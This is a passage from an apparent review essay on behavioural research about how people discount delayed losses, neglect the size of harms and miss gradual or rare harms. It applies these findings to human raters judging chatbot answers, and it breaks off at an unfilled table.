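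Other experiments disagree about how the size of a loss affects discounting. *Discounting of Delayed and Probabilistic Losses of Different Amounts* reported that people discounted larger losses less steeply than smaller ones, as they do with gains. *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task* also found this effect for losses, but it was weaker when the question emphasised the relative difference between the two amounts. The same increase can look small in dollars and large as a percentage, so part of the effect may depend on which of these the question leads people to compare.

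Averages also hide people who don't discount losses at all. Furrebøe (2020), in *The sign effect, systematic devaluations and zero discounting*, had 31 adults choose between hypothetical gains and between hypothetical losses, and examined each person's answers separately. With losses, some people gave a delayed payment the same weight at every delay, and others changed their answers without any clear pattern. *Sign effect in adolescents*, an experiment from the same year with 24 schoolchildren aged 14, again found that zero discounting of losses was common. These samples are too small to estimate how common such responses are in the general population, but they show that an average discount rate for losses may describe few of the people it was calculated from.

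Some people go further and prefer to take a loss early. Researchers call this negative discounting, because delay makes the loss count for more. *Choice patterns reveal qualitative individual differences* found it in about 15% of a large online sample. Many older experiments could not have detected it, because they offered only a choice between a smaller loss now and a larger one later. People who preferred to take losses early would always choose the smaller loss, but so would people who cared only about the total.

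*Behavioral effects in time preference for losses* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments designed to allow for both directions. About 100 students at a Chinese university took part in each, and the losses were at most 60 yuan (about $8) and less than 100 days away. The students actually paid the losses, but the researchers gave each of them extra money to cover the payment.

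In the first experiment, a computer adjusted pairs of delayed losses until the student found the two losses in each pair about equally bad. The researchers kept data from 98 students, who each completed three pairs. Students would accept a larger loss to pay later in 61% of the pairs, and to pay sooner in the other 39%. There were 42 students who favoured paying later in all three pairs, 19 who always favoured paying sooner, and 37 who favoured each at least once.

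The second experiment used matching. Across 180 questions, 37 of the 99 students always discounted in the ordinary direction, 2 always did the opposite, and 60 did both. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that some of this inconsistency may be measurement error, although they included check questions and excluded students who failed more than one.

The effect of a loss's size depended on whether students preferred to pay early or later. Larger losses weakened the preference for paying early in all three experiments. When students preferred to pay later, they discounted larger losses less steeply in the first and third experiments (the ordinary magnitude effect), but size made no difference in the second. A study that averages over all participants can therefore find a magnitude effect, no effect or a reversed one, depending on how many people of each kind it recruits and whether its questions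 let them say they prefer to pay early.

The effect could also reverse within the group that favoured paying later. The third experiment asked students to match a delayed loss with an immediate one. Among 72 students who gave usable answers in the ordinary direction, 29 discounted large losses less steeply than small ones, but 12 discounted them more steeply. Fan and colleagues explain the reversal with an idea that David Hardisty and others proposed in 2013: people gain a fixed amount of relief from getting any loss over with. The weight of a delayed loss is then

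V = d × A + b

where d is the fraction of its weight that the loss keeps after the delay, and b is the fixed cost of having it still to come. Suppose that d is 0.9 and b is $2. A $5 loss counts as $6.50 if it comes later, so the person pays it now. A $20 loss counts as $20 either way. A $500 loss counts as $452, so the person puts it off. The relief from paying is large compared with $5 and hardly matters beside $500.

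These results make it hard to argue that people neglect small losses because they are small and late. Some people discount them, others don't, and a substantial minority will pay extra to be rid of them. People's answers in the laboratory are also only weakly related to what they do with their own money. In Mansell and colleagues' data, the average correlation between patience about losses and 17 everyday behaviours was 0.09. The strongest correlation, with paying credit card bills on time, was 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the differences between people in that behaviour.

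### Harms to other people

Nearly all of these experiments concern the participant's own money, while a rater or reviewer usually judges harms to somebody else. Two common explanations for why people discount their own losses so little are dread (the unpleasantness of waiting for something bad) and dislike of being in debt. Neither may apply to someone else's losses. A rater has no reason to dread a stranger's late fees and no debt to clear, and so might discount those fees more steeply than their own. However, some motives for postponing one's own losses, such as being short of cash this month, also disappear.

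Environmental and health outcomes are closer to the rater's situation than money is. In 2009 Hardisty and Elke Weber published three studies in which people chose between financial, environmental and health outcomes that would occur immediately or after one or ten years. People discounted gains more than losses in all three areas. They discounted environmental outcomes about as much as money, and health losses less than other losses. This is some evidence that the sign effect extends beyond money, but people choosing between two levels of air quality or two illnesses usually imagine themselves among those affected.

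Gong, Krantz and Weber, in *Why Chinese Discount Future Financial and Environmental Gains but not Losses*, separated the value people get from using the environment from the value they place on its existence. Their Chinese and American participants discounted use value significantly more than money, and existence value about as much as money. Existence value is the closer parallel to a harm that falls on others, because it doesn't depend on the judge being there to benefit.

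The best-known evidence on how people weigh delayed deaths among strangers comes from surveys of 3,000 households that Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney published in 1994. Respondents chose between programmes that would save different numbers of lives now or in the future. The median respondent valued saving one person today as much as saving six people in 25 years, or 45 people in 100 years. These answers imply annual discount rates of about 7.4% over 25 years and 3.9% over 100 years. At a constant 7.4%, saving one person today would have been equivalent to saving nearly 1,300 people in 100 years. Respondents therefore applied lower rates over longer delays, roughly as hyperbolic discounting predicts.

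The surveys are better evidence that people will favour the present when they have to choose between programmes than that they think a death in 2126 matters a forty-fifth as much as one in 2026. Respondents may have assumed that medicine will improve and that the later people will have other ways to survive. Their answers may also have varied little with the number of lives at stake, as often happens in surveys about lives. The programmes save lives, which is a gain, and if the sign effect applies here, people would discount deaths that an action causes less steeply. Shane Frederick found in 2003 that the value people seem to place on future lives changes greatly with how the question is asked.

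### Does discounting make people miss distant harms?

It is tempting to infer from these experiments that people are bad at detecting distant harms. The inference needs five premises:

1. People give an outcome less weight when it comes later.
2. They do this with small harms to strangers, as well as with their own money.
3. Giving a harm less weight because it comes later is a mistake.
4. This mistake leads the judge to the wrong verdict.
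5. A judge who reaches the wrong verdict in this way has failed to detect the harm.

Experiments have established that people on average give less weight to delayed outcomes, although the evidence is stronger for gains than for losses and many individuals are exceptions. People plausibly also give less weight to delayed small harms to strangers, but there is little direct evidence for this. Researchers have mostly studied small losses to the participants themselves, or large and hypothetical harms to others.

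Whether discounting is a mistake depends on the reason for it. One good reason is that a distant harm may never happen. If there is about a 4.8% chance each year that something, such as a new treatment or a change in the law, will prevent the harm, the probability that it still happens after 25 years is about 30%. A judge is right to multiply the harm by this probability, which gives it the same weight as discounting at 5% a year.

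Uncertainty can also justify a discount rate that falls with time. Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of preventing a harm is 1% or 10%. The harm then has a 94.5% chance of surviving the first year. If that rate stayed constant, its chance of surviving 25 years would be 24%. The correct figure is 42%, because a harm that has survived for many years probably has the lower yearly chance of prevention. The biologist Peter Sozou proposed that this kind of reasoning could fully account for hyperbolic discounting. In *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007) tested the theory by asking people how likely they thought they were to receive delayed rewards and how much they valued them. The stated probabilities fell hyperbolically with delay.

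An experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma in 1995 also suggests that doubt explains part of people's impatience. When both payments were certain, 82% of participants chose 100 Dutch florins now over 110 in a month. When each payment had only a 50% chance of arriving, 39% chose the earlier one. The delay was the same in both cases, but in the second the immediate payment was uncertain too. Participants may doubt a delayed payment even when experimenters tell them to treat it as certain.

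If a rater has already allowed for the chance that users will pay on time, discounting further because the future is uncertain counts the same doubt twice. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues that lateness in itself doesn't make a harm less bad, and that people who are worried about uncertain predictions should discount for the uncertainty and not for the date. The distinction matters because, although forecasts generally become less accurate further into the future, some distant harms are nearly certain, such as the decay of a badly sealed container of waste.

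A judge who discounts delayed harms without good reason will often still choose the better answer. If two answers would each cause harm a year later, discounting reduces both harms by the same fraction, so the worse one still looks worse. If only one answer causes harm and the two are otherwise equal, the judge will choose correctly by giving that harm any weight at all. Discounting leads to errors when the judge compares a delayed harm with an immediate benefit or with a harm that occurs at a different time.

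The headphones case has this structure, because the friendlier answer is more pleasant to read now but costs some users money later. Suppose that 3 in every 100 readers will lose $60 to late fees next year, an average of $1.80 per reader, and that the pleasure of reading the cheerful line about treats is worth $1 to each reader. A judge who doesn't discount future losses will reject the friendlier answer. So will a judge who discounts at the average rate for losses in Mansell and colleagues' experiment, and so counts the fees as $1.23 to $1.29, depending on which formula extends the three-month figure to a year. But a judge who applies the average rate for gains will count the fees as $0.54 to $0.75 and pick the friendlier answer. A judge will pick it only if they discount a harm that is a year away by more than 44%.

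A judge who gives next year's late fees less weight than the same loss today has still noticed the fees, and may have predicted their size correctly. A judge who never thought of the fees would make the same choice, but telling both judges to count next year's dollars the same as today's would correct only the first judge's choice. Discounting experiments therefore can't support the premise that a judge who undervalues a harm has failed to notice or predict it.

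The argument does hold for a narrower class of cases, in which the benefit is immediate and the harm is decades away. Even moderate discount rates then produce very different weights. A harm of 100 due in 25 years counts as 61 at 2% a year, 30 at 5% and 9 at 10%. Two judges who agree on what will happen could weight the harm differently by a factor of more than six, and one could approve an action that the other would forbid.

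## Surveys and experiments on how people respond to the size of a harm

A judge who gives a distant harm its full weight may still respond too little to its size. Researchers have studied this tendency, called scope neglect, mostly by telling separate groups about harms of different sizes and comparing their answers. Participants don't have to estimate the size, so these studies test whether knowing it changes their response.

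### The bird study and the wilderness study

Economists use a survey method called contingent valuation to put a price on things that nobody buys or sells, such as the survival of a species. They describe a programme that would protect the thing and ask people how much they would pay for it. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues used the method in Atlanta shopping malls to ask about migrating birds that die in ponds of waste oil. One group read that a programme would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, according to *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation* (Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues, 2001). The median was $25 in all three groups.

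The number of birds rose a hundredfold, but the average payment rose by only 10%. Limited budgets can explain why the payment didn't rise a hundredfold, since few people could spend $8,000 on birds, but not why the average payment was no higher for 20,000 birds than for 2,000.

Peter Diamond and colleagues found something similar with land. They asked separate groups how much they would pay to keep loggers out of one of three wilderness areas in the western United States, of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. The amounts people offered did not differ significantly between the areas. Exxon, whose tanker had spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, sponsored both studies. Critics of contingent valuation have cited them ever since.

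The best-known explanation comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue that people often evaluate a set of similar things by reacting to a typical member of it. They then neglect the size of the set, much as people can neglect the length of a period when they estimate probabilities. People who read about 2,000 birds and people who read about 200,000 both picture one bird struggling in oil, feel about equally bad, and translate that feeling into a similar dollar amount.

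In support, Kahneman and colleagues describe a study of 1,441 museum visitors who evaluated 37 public issues. Some visitors said what they would pay, while others rated the importance of each issue, their political support for action, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. Ranking the issues by payment gave a similar order to ranking them by any of the ratings, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.84. This fits the idea that a payment is a way of expressing a feeling, but it could also mean that people pay more for what they consider important, so it doesn't establish why people ignored the number of birds.

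In another of their experiments, people read about companies whose products had injured somebody. They found the companies' behaviour equally outrageous whether the injury was mild or severe, but they wanted a harsher punishment and higher damages when it was severe. A judge can therefore take in the size of a harm and still give a verdict that doesn't reflect it, if the question is about how bad the behaviour was.

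### The case for the surveys

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, attributes the insensitivity to flaws in the surveys. Carson had helped value the damage from the Exxon spill, so both sides of this dispute had a stake in it, but several of his criticisms hold up.

The bird questionnaire described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population, 20,000 as "less than 1%" and 200,000 as "about 2%". Respondents who paid attention to the percentages saw three small shares that were hard to tell apart. Averages in surveys like this also depend heavily on a few people who name very large sums. David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered, and the averages for the three numbers of birds were $84, $62 and $122. Without the six largest answers, they were $38, $45 and $61. Removing answers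 after seeing the results is risky, but the medians, which extreme answers barely affect, also rose with the number of birds, from $25 to $30 to $50. Carson still concedes that the original bird study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity.

Carson's objection to the wilderness study is stronger. Diamond and colleagues used a statistical test that ignored which area was largest. Carson and Nicholas Flores tested the same data for an effect of acreage and found that payments rose with it. In another comparison from the study, people would pay an average of $29 to protect one area with about a tenth of the total acreage, and $79 to protect all 57 areas.

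Carson lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups offered significantly more for a larger benefit, including fewer traffic deaths and safer drinking water. A list of successes is little help in estimating how often such surveys fail, especially if researchers are less likely to publish failures. Heberlein and colleagues give a more useful count from Carson's work. Of 22 studies that tested for sensitivity to size, four found none and two had mixed results. Carson also cites a meta-analysis of surveys about haze in national parks by Kerry Smith and Laura Osborne, later published in 1996. The amounts people offered varied systematically with how much the view would improve.

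A survey can also fail to detect a real response to the size of a harm. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed surveys in which each person says yes or no to a single price. It compared 52 pairs of groups for which theory predicts which group should be willing to pay more. Nine of the pairs differed in the scope of a policy, and the rest differed in other ways, such as the size of a health risk. The share of pairs with a significant difference in the predicted direction ranged from 26% to 73%, depending only on how the analyst turned the yes-or-no answers into an average payment. Whitehead and colleagues warn against using these figures to judge contingent valuation as a whole. Still, given this range, a single failed test is weak evidence that people ignored the size of a harm, and a single successful test is less secure evidence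 that they responded to it.

### When a weak response is reasonable

Most of this evidence suggests that people respond to size at least sometimes, but it doesn't show that they respond enough. Economists measure the strength of the response by scope elasticity, the percentage change in payment for a 1% change in size. An elasticity of 0 means size has no effect, and 1 means payment rises in proportion to size. If the elasticity is constant, it equals the logarithm of the ratio of two payments divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the corresponding sizes.

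| Comparison | Increase in size | Increase in average payment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, shopping malls | 100 times | 1.1 times | 0.02 |
| Birds, thinking aloud, without the six largest answers | 100 times | 1.6 times | 0.10 |
| One wilderness area and all 57 | about 10 times | 2.8 times | 0.44 |

The wilderness result easily passes a statistical test, yet people offered less than three times as much for about ten times as much land. Economists disagree about whether that is enough. Some accept any elasticity clearly above zero, while others have suggested a minimum of 0.2 or 0.5 (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020, *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*). With an elasticity of 0.2, making a harm 100 times as large multiplies the payment by only about 2.5.

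Lopes and Kipperberg asked Norwegians what they would pay to prevent an oil spill in the Arctic. Separate groups read about a small, medium, large or very large spill. The average amount was 1,086 kroner for the small spill and 1,869 for the very large one, and only the difference between these two sizes was statistically significant. The effect of spill size was clearer when the analysis accounted for respondents' doubts about whether the prevention programme would work.

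Such doubts are one good reason for a weak response. In a survey about horse farms in Kentucky, people offered less to save all the farms than to save 75% of them, probably because they didn't believe anyone could save them all. Another reason is that each additional unit of a good may be worth less than the one before. People in a study of giant pandas would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares of habitat and almost nothing for another hectare once there were 200. An increase can even be unwelcome, for example to someone who would welcome 300 wolves in the region but not 800.

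These reasons apply to people deciding what to buy, but mostly not to a judge rating how much an action harms other people. The judge isn't spending their own money, and if 100,000 users each lose $60, the last user's loss is as bad as the first's, so twice as many users means twice as much harm. Ratings can still rise too little with the size of the harm, even when the judge makes no mistake, because many judges have to answer on a short scale. A rater who gives one user's late fees a 2 out of 7 can't record a harm 100,000 times as large.

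### Lives saved and the number at risk

*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) tested whether people value saving the same number of lives differently depending on how many people are in danger. In the study, 54 students compared aid programmes, two of which would each provide clean water and save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera. One served a camp of 11,000 people and the other a camp of 250,000. The students did not compare these two directly, but the small-camp programme did better against programmes for roads or jobs than the large-camp programme did. When the researchers then asked outright, 44% said it was better to save the lives in the small camp, 42% had no preference and 14% favoured the large camp.

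A second experiment asked 162 students about sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day. The plane would meet another 45% of the need in small camps and another 2% in large ones. Students rated the benefit at 6.5 out of 8 for the small camps and 4.5 for the large ones. They would send the plane 93% of the time for small camps and 59% of the time for large ones. These figures leave out students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.

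In the third experiment, 165 students said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. The diseases killed 15,000, 160,000 or 290,000 people a year. About 65% of the students set a higher minimum when the disease killed more people, with median answers of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, with a median of only 100, so they were willing to pay far more for each life saved.

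Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call the pattern psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the senses. Just as a candle is obvious in a dark room but makes no visible difference in sunlight, a rescue may seem to matter less when many people are dying. They also cite a study in which people judged the size of wars from their death tolls. Perceived size grew roughly as the number of deaths to the power of 0.32, so a war with ten times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large. When people were given deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent was 0.99, so perceived size was almost exactly proportional to the daily number of deaths.

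Attempts to replicate the proportion effect have had mixed results. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the first two experiments with 4,799 people in Britain and the United States. Both attempts at the water-plane experiment reproduced the original result. All three attempts at the first experiment found the opposite of the original result, with people preferring to save 4,500 lives in the larger camp. One possible reason for the difference is that participants in the water-plane experiment were told what percentage of the need each flight would meet, whereas those in the first experiment were told only the number of lives and the size of the camp. People seem to be swayed by a proportion stated in the question, but the evidence that they work out proportions themselves and value lives accordingly is now weak.

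### Blame for larger and smaller wrongs

Judging a wrong is a different task from valuing a rescue, and *Is an eye truly for an eye?* (Tan, Anderson and Basu, 2025) examined it in four experiments with about 1,600 participants in total. Participants compared two agents who had done the same kind of thing to different extents. In one experiment, Jackie had stolen $350 from an employer and Kris had stolen $250. Participants rated how much more blameworthy Jackie was on a scale from 1 (equally) to 7 (much more), and the average was 1.9. When Jackie and Kris had instead donated those sums to charity, the average rating for how much more praiseworthy Jackie was rose to 2.9. In all four experiments, participants distinguished less between the two agents when assigning blame than when assigning praise.

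A low score for blame may be reasonable, because many people think that theft is wrong mainly for what it reveals about the thief, and an extra $100 reveals little. But one experiment also asked about consequences. Participants read that Jackie had spent 200 hours vandalising walls and Kris 100, and rated how much more impact Jackie's actions had on others. The average rating was 3.2, compared with 4.0 when the two had spent those hours cleaning walls. Participants seemed to think that doubling the hours made less difference to others when the work was vandalism than when it was cleaning.

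Tan and colleagues think that wrongdoing provokes stronger feelings, and that people who judge by feeling pay less attention to amounts. Participants who judged wrongdoing did describe their approach as somewhat more emotional, but these were self-reports, and their link to the verdicts was only a correlation. The theory also relies on a 2004 experiment in which people who saw photographs of pandas offered about as much to save one panda as four, while people who saw dots instead offered much more for four. FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, an entry in a replication database, records a mixed result for an attempt to repeat that research.

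### Cases judged alone and side by side

Most of the people who ignored the number of birds had nothing to compare it with, and both 2,000 and 200,000 dead birds sound like a lot. Christopher Hsee has studied how people's judgments change when they see two options together (joint evaluation) instead of one at a time (separate evaluation). In one experiment (Hsee, 1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than one with the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one.

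*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) attributes this to how easy each feature is to judge alone. Anyone can see that a broken plate is bad, but few people know whether 31 pieces is a generous set. A feature that is hard to judge has little effect until people have a second option to compare.

There are remedies besides showing people a second option. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on the applicant's score on an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score, and the researchers varied what else the student knew.

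| What the student knew | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students rated the best and worst possible scores nearly the same when they had no reference point, but more than five points apart when they knew the full range. A reference point might also help people judge harm. A reviewer who reads that an error will cost customers $60 each may not know whether that is serious, and could respond more sensibly after learning what such errors usually cost.

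*Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk about a 403-person replication of Hsee's 1998 experiments, reports that participants who saw only one option again valued the lesser one more highly. The evidence that people prefer the larger option when they see both was weaker.

Contingent valuation surveys are consistent with Hsee's original results. Carson reports that people who are each asked about several sizes almost always offer more for the larger ones. Critics reply that anyone would do so just to be consistent, without caring about the amounts. But in a survey about raising the water level of Mono Lake in California, people valued the first two rises highly and the third very little, apparently because the third would topple many of the lake's famous rock towers.

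Raters who train chatbots usually compare two answers, which should make them more sensitive to differences in harm, but only those they can see. Putting the two headphones answers side by side makes the line about treats stand out, but it doesn't show how many users will pay late fees.

### Slight harms and small risks

Nearly all of these studies vary the number of birds, acres or people, and the harm to each bird or refugee is severe. They are therefore most relevant to harms that are obvious in a single case and large in total. Extending their findings to slight harms gives two different predictions.

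If people respond to the size of a harm as they did to the death tolls of wars, they will give small harms too much weight compared with large ones. With an exponent of 0.32, a harm one hundredth the size of another would seem nearly a quarter as large. Judges would then underrate catastrophes but give plenty of attention to a single modest loss.

Kahneman's account is less encouraging when a slight harm affects many people. A judge who pictures a typical case will imagine one person annoyed by a late fee, and will feel about the same mild concern whether the fee affects ten users or 100,000. Such a judge would think it worse for one user to lose $6,000 than for 100,000 users to lose $60 each, although the second total is a thousand times larger. This prediction is plausible, but the experiments on birds and refugees don't test it. A test would have to vary both the loss per person and the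 number of people who suffer it.

Surveys provide more direct evidence about harms that are small because they are improbable. In some early surveys on food safety, people would pay about the same to remove a larger risk as a smaller one. Carson notes that at least one of these was a short telephone survey, and that the cause may have been the format or a general difficulty in explaining small risks. In other surveys, on pesticides in grapefruit and on drinking water, people offered more for larger reductions in risk. In a study of toxic chemicals in fish, people asked about a full programme of warnings to anglers offered no more than people asked about a partial one, until the researchers made the questionnaire easier to understand. People can apparently respond to the size of a small risk when it is stated clearly.

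## Experiments on noticing delayed causes and gradual change

The people in those surveys learned about the birds and the fish from a questionnaire. A judge facing a real decision has to notice the harm first, which may be difficult if the harm comes long after its cause, grows in very small steps or rarely occurs.

### Delay between cause and effect

In an experiment published by Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson in 1989, people pressed a key and judged how strongly it caused a triangle to light up on a computer screen. Each press had a 75% chance of working. People recognised the connection when the triangle lit up straight away, but when the delay was longer than two seconds, they no longer distinguished a key that worked from one that did nothing. Other researchers have repeated this result many times, although in some experiments people still detected a connection with a four-second delay.

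*Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning* reports a similar test with 91 people, delays of zero, two and five seconds, and causes that worked either 75% or 50% of the time. Ratings of the causes fell as the delay grew, and delay affected them at least as much as the strength of the cause did, by a standard measure of effect size. Delay also made people worse at telling the stronger cause from the weaker one, so it reduced their sensitivity and didn't just make them reluctant to call anything a cause. The same people chose between earlier and later rewards, and their choices were unrelated to their performance on the causal task, so someone who steeply discounts delayed outcomes is not necessarily bad at noticing delayed causes.

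Delay makes a cause harder to identify because other possible causes occur in the meantime. Suppose someone presses the key at random moments, on average once every two seconds. If the triangle lights up half a second after the press that caused it, there is a 78% chance that no other press came in between. If it takes four seconds, the chance is 14%, and on average two other presses come between the cause and the flash. The person sees presses with no immediate result and flashes that don't closely follow any press, so the evidence for a connection looks weaker than it is.

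Researchers disagree about whether delay itself weakens causal learning. An older explanation, from theories of associative learning, is that each pairing of a cause and an effect strengthens a mental link between them, but less so when the gap is longer. Buehner and May (2003), in *Rethinking temporal contiguity and the judgement of causality*, argued that the earlier experiments had confused delay with weak evidence by letting people press a key whenever they liked. They also found that a delay impaired people's judgements less when they expected one. In a 2004 experiment, they removed the effect of delay completely by changing the instructions. This is hard to explain if delay weakens learning automatically. If expectations matter, an effect can also come too soon for people to attribute it to the cause, as when a headache starts ten seconds after somebody swallows a slow-release pill.

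More recent experiments have used much longer delays. In a 16-day study by Yiwen Zhang and Benjamin Rottman (2023), the effect followed the cause after 0, 3, 9 or 21 hours. People learned more slowly when the delay was longer, but by the end all four groups had learned the connection about equally well. In *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, Rottman and Zhang (2025) found that people could also notice a change in the strength of a cause, such as a medicine starting to work better. Existing theories of causal learning had not predicted this.

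We can therefore infer little from the two-second limit about harms that are years away. But intervening causes become a bigger problem over long periods, because ordinary life is much busier than an experiment. Someone who pays a late fee a year after reading the headphones advice may have made 300 purchases since then. They also get only one chance to make the connection, while Zhang and Rottman's participants had many. Knowing what to look for can help even over decades, as when a patient's remark prompted Herbst and other doctors to ask about DES.

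Raters never see the late fees. If expectations matter as much as Buehner and May's results suggest, telling raters which delayed harms to look for would probably help more than giving them more conversations to read.

### Change in small steps

A harm can be visible from the start and still escape notice because it grows slowly. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) tested this idea by giving 76 people, mostly students, a role modelled on auditing. In each round, participants saw a photograph of a jar that held about $10 in pennies and an estimate of the amount. They could approve the estimate by signing a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10%. For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups saw the same inflated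 estimates in the last six rounds. Participants who had seen the gradual rise approved these estimates 52% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had seen the sudden jump.

People can approve an estimate they know is wrong, and the payments here gave them little reason not to. Approvers earned 4% of any estimate they approved, or 56 cents for $14. They also faced a one-in-ten chance of a check, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was off by more than 10%, so approving such an estimate cost them 50 cents on average. To find out what people believed, Gino and Bazerman ran a second experiment in which 74 participants approved estimates for twelve rounds and then made their own, with payment only for accurate ones. Those who had seen the gradual rise put the jar's contents at $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for the others. Taken at face value, the small steps had shifted people's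 idea of a normal jar by a little over a quarter of the distance to $14.

The results should no longer count as evidence. Bazerman later took part in a direct replication that did not confirm them. In a statement on *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, Many Co-Authors' page about the source of the paper's data, Bazerman reports having "lost faith in the paper's claims". According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's experiments, and Bazerman never had the raw data. FORRT's *Failed replications* lists the paper among findings whose recorded replications all failed. The paper also contains at least one statistical error. Its test of approvals in the second experiment assumes 200 judgments, but 74 people judged two estimates each, for a total of 148.

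Studies in more realistic settings provide little support either. In *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, auditors evaluated decisions by financial executives, some of whom had moved gradually from minor indiscretions to misreporting. Whether the decline had been gradual did not affect the auditors' evaluations. The small steps apparently didn't make them less alert, but they didn't treat those steps as a warning sign either. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* concerns people's own conduct, not their judgment of others. In its four experiments, participants were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when the opportunity came suddenly than when they had worked up to it through minor ones.

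Better evidence that people's idea of normal changes as conditions do comes from research on the weather. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, 2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the weather posts in each county each week, and compared the week's temperature with the local average for the same week in 1981–1990. People posted more about the weather when it was unusually cold for a cold season, or unusually hot in hot and humid conditions. But where the same unusual cold had returned every year for more than five years, it no longer prompted extra posts. The pattern fits people comparing the weather with what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, and giving the most weight to the most recent of those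 years.

When people's baseline moves like this, they can miss a change of any size, as long as it is slow. Suppose a town warms by 0.05°C a year, and its residents compare each year with the average of the years from two to eight years before. That average is centred five years back, so every year seems 0.25°C warmer than normal. After 60 years the town is 3°C warmer, but the latest year still seems only 0.25°C too warm, and an ordinary cool year will seem colder than normal. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate under high greenhouse gas emissions. They found that, on average, 26% of years this century would seem cooler than normal, despite large increases in temperature.

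Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped posting about the weather because it no longer bothered them. They measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Unusual cold, and unusual heat in humid places, still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of repetition, so the discomfort lasted even though people no longer remarked on its cause.

These findings concern real changes over years, so they require less extrapolation than the laboratory results. However, the posts cover less than three years, and the estimate of how fast the baseline moves comes from comparing places with different weather histories rather than from following the same people for a decade. The results for heat are less precise than those for cold. Posting is also only a rough measure of noticing, because people may stop mentioning something they still notice.

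A written record stays the same while people adapt to change, but its format affects how large the change looks. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports experiments with 799 people. In a version that *Informing the Boiling Frog* describes, participants saw a chart of either a fictional town's winter temperatures or whether its lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the strength of the trend in the two charts. People who saw the yes-or-no record of the lake thought that climate change had affected the town more. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations, so the average person who saw the lake record perceived a greater effect than about 66% of those who saw the temperatures. The people who saw the lake record also thought that the temperature had changed more, although their chart didn't show temperatures.

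In a follow-up with 398 people, those who saw the yes-or-no chart were more likely to report a sudden shift, and agreed more closely on when it had happened. The researchers call the shift an illusion because the underlying change was gradual. The yes-or-no format may therefore make viewers more willing to report a change without making them better at detecting one. Only a test that included records with no real trend could settle this. Even so, someone checking a user's payment history for signs of trouble would probably notice more in a list showing which months had a late fee than in a slowly rising average.

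### Rare harms

Most cases that raters and reviewers see are harmless, and this affects how they respond to the few that aren't. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for a tool, in a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

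Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported in 2013 that radiologists missed 12% of breast cancers in a test set where half the cases had cancer, but 30% of the same cancers when the cases were slipped into the radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, examined even rarer targets across millions of searches in a luggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity might not explain the whole gap.

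The effect occurs partly because people who get used to finding nothing respond too quickly. In one version of the laboratory task, they caught many of their mistakes when they could take back their last answer. Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that rare targets usually reduce false alarms as well as hits, which suggests that people also demand more evidence before reporting a target. They also give up sooner on images in which they have found nothing.

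A stricter criterion can be reasonable. In the signal detection model, the judge does best by flagging a case when the evidence favours harm by more than a certain ratio:

β = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Here p is the base rate, and β is how many times more likely the judge's impression must be if the case is harmful than if it is harmless. The table applies this formula to a judge with a d′ of 2.

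| Base rate | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | β | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
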